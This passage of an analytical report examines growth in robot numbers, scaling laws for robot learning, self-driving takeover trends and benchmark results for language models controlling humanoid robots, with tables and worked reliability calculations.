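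More cautious forecasts did better. UNECE predicted in 2005 that sales of industrial robots would grow about 6 percent a year to 121,000 in 2008, which was only 7 percent too high. It also predicted that 7 million personal robots would be sold between 2005 and 2008, but about 5 million were.

### Doubling every nine months

Rosenblatt's review of Singer's book reported that robots were doubling in number every nine months. The book's figures for personal robots contradict this. Singer gives 2 million for 2004 and 4.1 million for 2007, a doubling in just under three years. Doubling every nine months would have produced 32 million by 2007.

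Singer may have mistaken a forecast for a count when he gave the figure of 4.1 million. In October 2004, a UN survey forecast that there would be 4.1 million domestic robots by the end of 2007. The 2 million for 2004 also includes more than 900,000 toys and other entertainment robots. For the same categories of robot, UNECE and IFR figures show total sales of personal robots rising from 2.1 million to 7.2 million between 2004 and 2008, a doubling every 27 months.

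The number of military robots did grow faster. Foster-Miller, which made the Talon bomb-disposal robot, doubled its sales of the robot every year for four years. iRobot's military business grew by up to 60 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. In a 2009 article, Singer put the number of US ground robots in Iraq at 150 at the end of 2004 and a projected 12,000 at the end of 2008. That is a doubling every seven or eight months, so the nine-month figure may have come from this war. But four of the six doublings happened in 2005, when the army was starting from almost nothing. After that, the doubling time was about 15 months.

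### Congress's targets for unmanned weapons

In 2000, the US Congress passed a law that set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, unmanned by 2010. The law also set a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

The armed forces missed both targets. The joint Air Force and Navy programme for an unmanned strike aircraft ended in 2006. The Navy's X-47B, which grew out of it, first flew in 2011 and never entered service. In 2009 the Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, which was meant to supply armed robotic vehicles. The Army had sent three SWORDS, armed versions of the Talon, to Iraq in 2007 but used them only in fixed positions.

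The aircraft target would have looked like a success if it had been measured against all US military aircraft, nearly a third of which were unmanned by early 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the unmanned aircraft were Ravens, hand-launched scouts weighing two kilograms. Small, cheap unmanned aircraft had spread quickly, but ones that could replace a bomber had not arrived.

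### Drone production since 2022

Ukraine's production of military drones is the clearest case of rapid growth in robot numbers. Officials give rough figures of a few thousand drones made in 2022, about 2.2 million in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. If the 2022 figure was 5,000, production doubled every two to three months until 2024, and the doubling time then lengthened to about 14 months.

Most of these are small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars. Workshops could assemble them from motors, cameras, batteries and flight computers that Chinese factories already made for hobbyists. The government bought as many as it could afford, and the basic technology did not limit production. Wright's law helped keep prices low, but money and urgent demand were the main causes of the growth.

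Each drone's performance improved far less. A typical attack quadcopter still carries one or two kilograms over 10 or 20 kilometres, because its battery limits both weight and range. An attack drone flies only once, so the number produced also differs from the number in service. At 4 million a year, Ukraine uses about 11,000 a day, and much of its output replaces drones it has already used.

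## Robot skill and learning

A skilful robot has to recognise objects and choose the right movements, and cheaper parts and rising sales do not give it those abilities. Developers now train models for both tasks in much the same way as they train language models. That kind of training has brought exponential growth on METR's tests of software work. Nobody has a comparable record for robots, so the evidence has to come from experiments on how robots learn, from self-driving cars and from a few recent tests.

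### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that people find sight and movement effortless because animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives a common modern version of this claim, that reasoning takes little computation and basic physical skills take a great deal.

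Taken literally, that version implies that cheap computing should have solved the problem. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. A $699 graphics card passed it in 2017. He later raised the estimate tenfold, and a $1,600 card came close to the higher figure in 2022. His forecast of computing power was therefore good, even cautious. But no robot in 2022 could find its way around a messy kitchen as well as a small child, and developers still needed a way to turn computation into skill.

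The paradox also makes progress hard to judge by eye. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that people, himself included, are bad at judging it. Acrobatics that few humans can do may be easier for a robot than picking up a Coke can.

### Learning by imitation

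Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. As Physics World explains, developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on examples of robot tasks. To record these examples, a person typically steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system saves the images and each movement. The person repeats the task hundreds of times, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the movements the person made. In use, the robot makes the predicted movements, takes new images and repeats the cycle.

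Training robots on demonstrations has worked better than some experts expected. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had designed tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, thinking they would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

When a robot learns by imitation, a small error can put it in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Skills also transfer imperfectly between machines. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, points out that a humanoid reaching across a table may have to shift its hips and feet to stay upright, which a fixed arm doesn't need to do.

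### How much data halves the failure rate

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers on robot models and on language models that control robots. They extracted tests in which researchers had trained the same system on different amounts of data, and fitted each one with

failure rate = (A/D)^α + E,

where *D* is the number of demonstrations, *E* is a floor, and *A* and α are constants. If the floor is zero, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The median α across 131 tests was 0.217, which means 24 times as much. Halving it by enlarging the model instead takes a 56-fold increase in size.

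The best success rates in the studies averaged 67 percent. At the median exponent, raising that to 99 percent would take about 10 million times as much data. Performance improved much more slowly with data on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, which is a problem for general-purpose robots because they must handle unfamiliar tasks.

These exponents are rough. Only 13 percent of the papers tested scaling, and many tests had just three data points, which a curve with three adjustable numbers can often fit exactly. Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot models gain more from scale than language models do, because the exponents for language are smaller. But the two sets of exponents are not directly comparable, because those for robots describe failed tasks and those for language describe loss.

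A controlled experiment that varied the training data more carefully gave much better results. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They trained separate models to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad, using demonstrations from between one and 32 objects, places or object-place pairs. Testers then scored each model on every step of its task, using objects or places that were not in its training data.

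The shortfall from a perfect score fell as a power of the number of objects or places. Sartor and Thompson quote exponents from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the shortfall took two to five times as many objects or places. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 places, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, success rates on four tasks ranged from 85 to 92.5 percent. Four people collected all the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

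Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 combinations of place and object. At the pace of that afternoon, the same four people would need about 19 afternoons, if they could find that many different places as easily. This is practical for one task, but the model would still only be able to move a mouse. The prediction also extends a line through six data points to 37 times the largest number of combinations tested.

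### The cost of precision

Factories often need accuracy more than variety. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a hole and varied the gap between them. The exponent was 0.72 with a 10-millimetre gap and 0.19 with a 4-millimetre gap.

| Test | Exponent | Increase in data that halves failures |
|---|---|---|
| All robot studies, median (Sartor and Thompson) | 0.217 | 24-fold |
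| Familiar tasks, mean (Sartor and Thompson) | 0.389 | 6-fold |
| Unfamiliar tasks, mean (Sartor and Thompson) | 0.155 | 88-fold |
| New objects or places, fastest (Lin and colleagues) | 0.844 | 2.3-fold |
| New objects or places, slowest (Lin and colleagues) | 0.446 | 4.7-fold |
| Peg with a 10 mm gap (Xu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 2.6-fold |
| Peg with a 4 mm gap (Xu and colleagues) | 0.19 | 38-fold |

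The rows for Lin and colleagues count objects or places instead of demonstrations, and shortfall in score instead of failures.

Xu and colleagues found that the demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *N*, followed

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where *P* is the gap and *m*, *n* and *c* are constants. As the gap approaches *c*, the data needed grow without limit. For the peg, *c* was about 2.4 millimetres. A camera on the robot's wrist or a better demonstrator lowered it, so some limits on accuracy yield to better equipment and not to more data. Each point came from a single training run in simulation, and the smallest gap tested was well above *c*, so its exact value is uncertain.

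### Larger datasets in 2026

Experiments in 2026 used far more data and mostly found that adding data still improved results. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks and three types of robot rose steadily as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters and found that model size mattered less than the amount of data.

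Recordings of people are cheaper than recordings of robots and can also help robots learn. In *UniWAM* (2026), human video began to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks only once the robot data reached about 1,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person human video and tested them on a robot benchmark. With more video, the success rate stayed between 87 and 89 percent in familiar scenes but rose from 49 to 73 percent in new ones, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours.

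On that line, each doubling of the video adds about 2.7 percentage points to success in new scenes. If developers doubled their video every year, success would therefore rise only linearly. Reaching 99 percent would take about 39 million hours of video, if the line held that far.

### Robot data and text

Language models learned from trillions of words already on the internet, but no such archive exists for movement. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the company Generalist collected more than half a million hours of data with wearable pincers that record people's hands at work. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 million hours to read ten trillion words, over a thousand times the length of Generalist's recordings. An hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, but much of it is repetitive.

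The supply of robot training data has grown quickly. Physical Intelligence trained its first model on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions another company's model, Dyna-2, trained on a million hours of human and robot video. That is a hundredfold increase in about two years, or a doubling every three to four months. The hours are not equally useful, since the second dataset includes video of people. If they were, and Sartor and Thompson's median exponent applied, failures would halve about every year and a half.

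Recording a million hours of data also takes about 500 people a year of full-time work, and another hundredfold increase would take 50,000. Companies are looking for cheaper sources. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* describes cameras that film people cooking at home and working in an Indian textile workshop. Simulation can generate data without people, but skills learned there often work less well on real robots.

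### Self-driving on METR's scale

Cars are the only physical machines for which METR has published a time-horizon trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes back control, and METR counted an hour without one as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements from surveys and two tracking apps, weighted city and highway miles equally, and assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

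Suppose a car averages 400 miles between disengagements. At 40 miles per hour, that is ten hours of driving. If the risk of a disengagement is the same at every moment, the car has a 50 percent chance of driving ln 2 × 10, or 6.9, hours without one. This is its time horizon at 50 percent reliability. At 99 percent reliability, the horizon is about six minutes.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, while METR's time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 196 days. Over five years, the first rate would give 8-fold growth and the second about 640-fold. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed widely.

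Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they doubled about as fast. Robots could also be years behind and still be improving at the same rate. The Tesla data suggest slower improvement in one physical task, driving, although drivers may have used the system only where they trusted it. METR thought Waymo's driverless taxis were probably far ahead of Tesla, but it lacked the data to include them.

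Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles provide a longer record of takeovers by test drivers. The average distance between takeovers doubled every 13 months, from 1,244 miles in 2015, when the project was still part of Google, to 29,945 in 2020. In 2021 it fell to 7,965 miles, probably because Waymo tested more on San Francisco's harder streets rather than because the cars had become worse. Measured from 2015 to 2021, the doubling time is 27 months.

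Mileage without a safety driver has grown faster. Waymo had driven 1 million such miles by January 2023 and 127 million by September 2025, a doubling every four and a half months. Mileage measures the size of the service. According to the company's own analyses, its rate of crashes with injuries was 85 percent below that of human drivers over the first 7 million miles and about 80 percent below over the 127 million, so its safety advantage did not grow with mileage.

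Averages can also hide specific weaknesses. According to Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Vehicles News*, the US road safety regulator escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas in March 2026, partly because Full Self-Driving might fail to warn drivers in poor visibility.

### Language models in control of robots

General-purpose language models became much better at controlling robots in 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested nine of them on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts.

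Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists scores that give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Four pairs of models from the same developers show how much newer versions improved.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
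| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |

Three of the four pairs gained at least 20 points within months, so progress in general models carries over to robots, though unevenly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on Artificial Analysis' two main indices, which measure general and coding ability, but Astra scored 17 points higher with the robot.

Progress also varied by task. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt to move a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

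The same split appears on another benchmark, RoboDojo. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. Astra briefly led the overall ranking because enough of the 42 tasks required general knowledge.

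A robot's performance depends heavily on the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. In Artificial Analysis' test, a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. Laurente-Ticong also describes a test by the evaluator Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the same model, better control software raised successes from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Someone who compared only the two results could mistake the improvement for a large advance in AI.

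Researchers disagree about whether one large model could handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it could. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on board a robot. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most tasks. A smaller model on the robot could make the quick corrections while a language model plans. This would let robots benefit from better planning before their hands improve.

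### Demonstrations and repeated tests

*Understanding Robots* notes that robotics has nothing like METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone usually has to reset the objects after each trial, so real-world benchmarks contain few tasks. One startup needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. Leading American companies also rarely submit their best models to independent tests.

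RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is one of the few benchmarks with several years of results. The best published average on its standard 18 tasks rose from about 49 percent in 2022 to about 87 percent in early 2025, so the failure rate halved roughly every 14 months. Scores now have little room to rise. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that the best systems score nearly 90 percent on RLBench but only 12.4 percent on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of household tasks. Fast progress on RLBench is therefore of little use in predicting when robots will manage the tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K.

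Most other evidence consists of only one or two results, too few to show whether growth is exponential. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the fastest robot ran 100 metres in more than 20 seconds in 2025 and in 8.86 seconds in 2026, according to Understanding AI. Speed more than doubled in a year, although some of the sprinters could not stop and ran into a barrier. Four more years of growth at that rate would give an implausible speed of nearly 300 metres per second.

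Changes in the task cause the same problem for robot hands. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's success rates for its summer 2026 model on one humanoid: 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent for screwing one in and 32 percent for a task with a dustpan. In November, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, as a proof of concept. Without the old model's score on car parts or the new model's score with a dustpan, nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from the two announcements.

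### Reliability

Jobs have many steps, and a robot has to get all of them right. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whole workflows in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of nine language models completed any of the 16 workflows when it had to control a realistic robot body. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. It also succeeded at 46 of 80 separate tasks in which the starting position was already prepared.

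Much of the difference arises because success rates multiply across steps. If a workflow has five steps and the robot succeeds at each 46/80 of the time, it completes the whole workflow about 6 percent of the time. To complete the workflow 90 percent of the time, it needs a success rate of nearly 98 percent at every step. With moderate gains on single steps, the success rate on whole jobs can therefore stay close to zero for a long time, then rise quickly.

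Even a 96 percent success rate means frequent mistakes in a factory. A robot that handles one part every 30 seconds would fail about every 12 minutes. At 99 percent, the reliability Generalist announced, it would fail every 50 minutes, and at 99.9 percent about once in an eight-hour shift. Going from 96 to 99.9 percent, a 40-fold cut in failures, would take about 13,000 times as much data at Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for familiar tasks, so engineers are likely to look for other remedies, such as holding the parts in fixed positions.

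Trying again is the simplest remedy when a failure does no damage. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time, notices its failures and retries once will succeed 99.8 percent of the time if the attempts are independent. Programmers can likewise test an AI's code and discard it if it fails, so even a 50 percent success rate is useful. But a robot that breaks a plate cannot retry with it. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and told the models that it was fragile, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.
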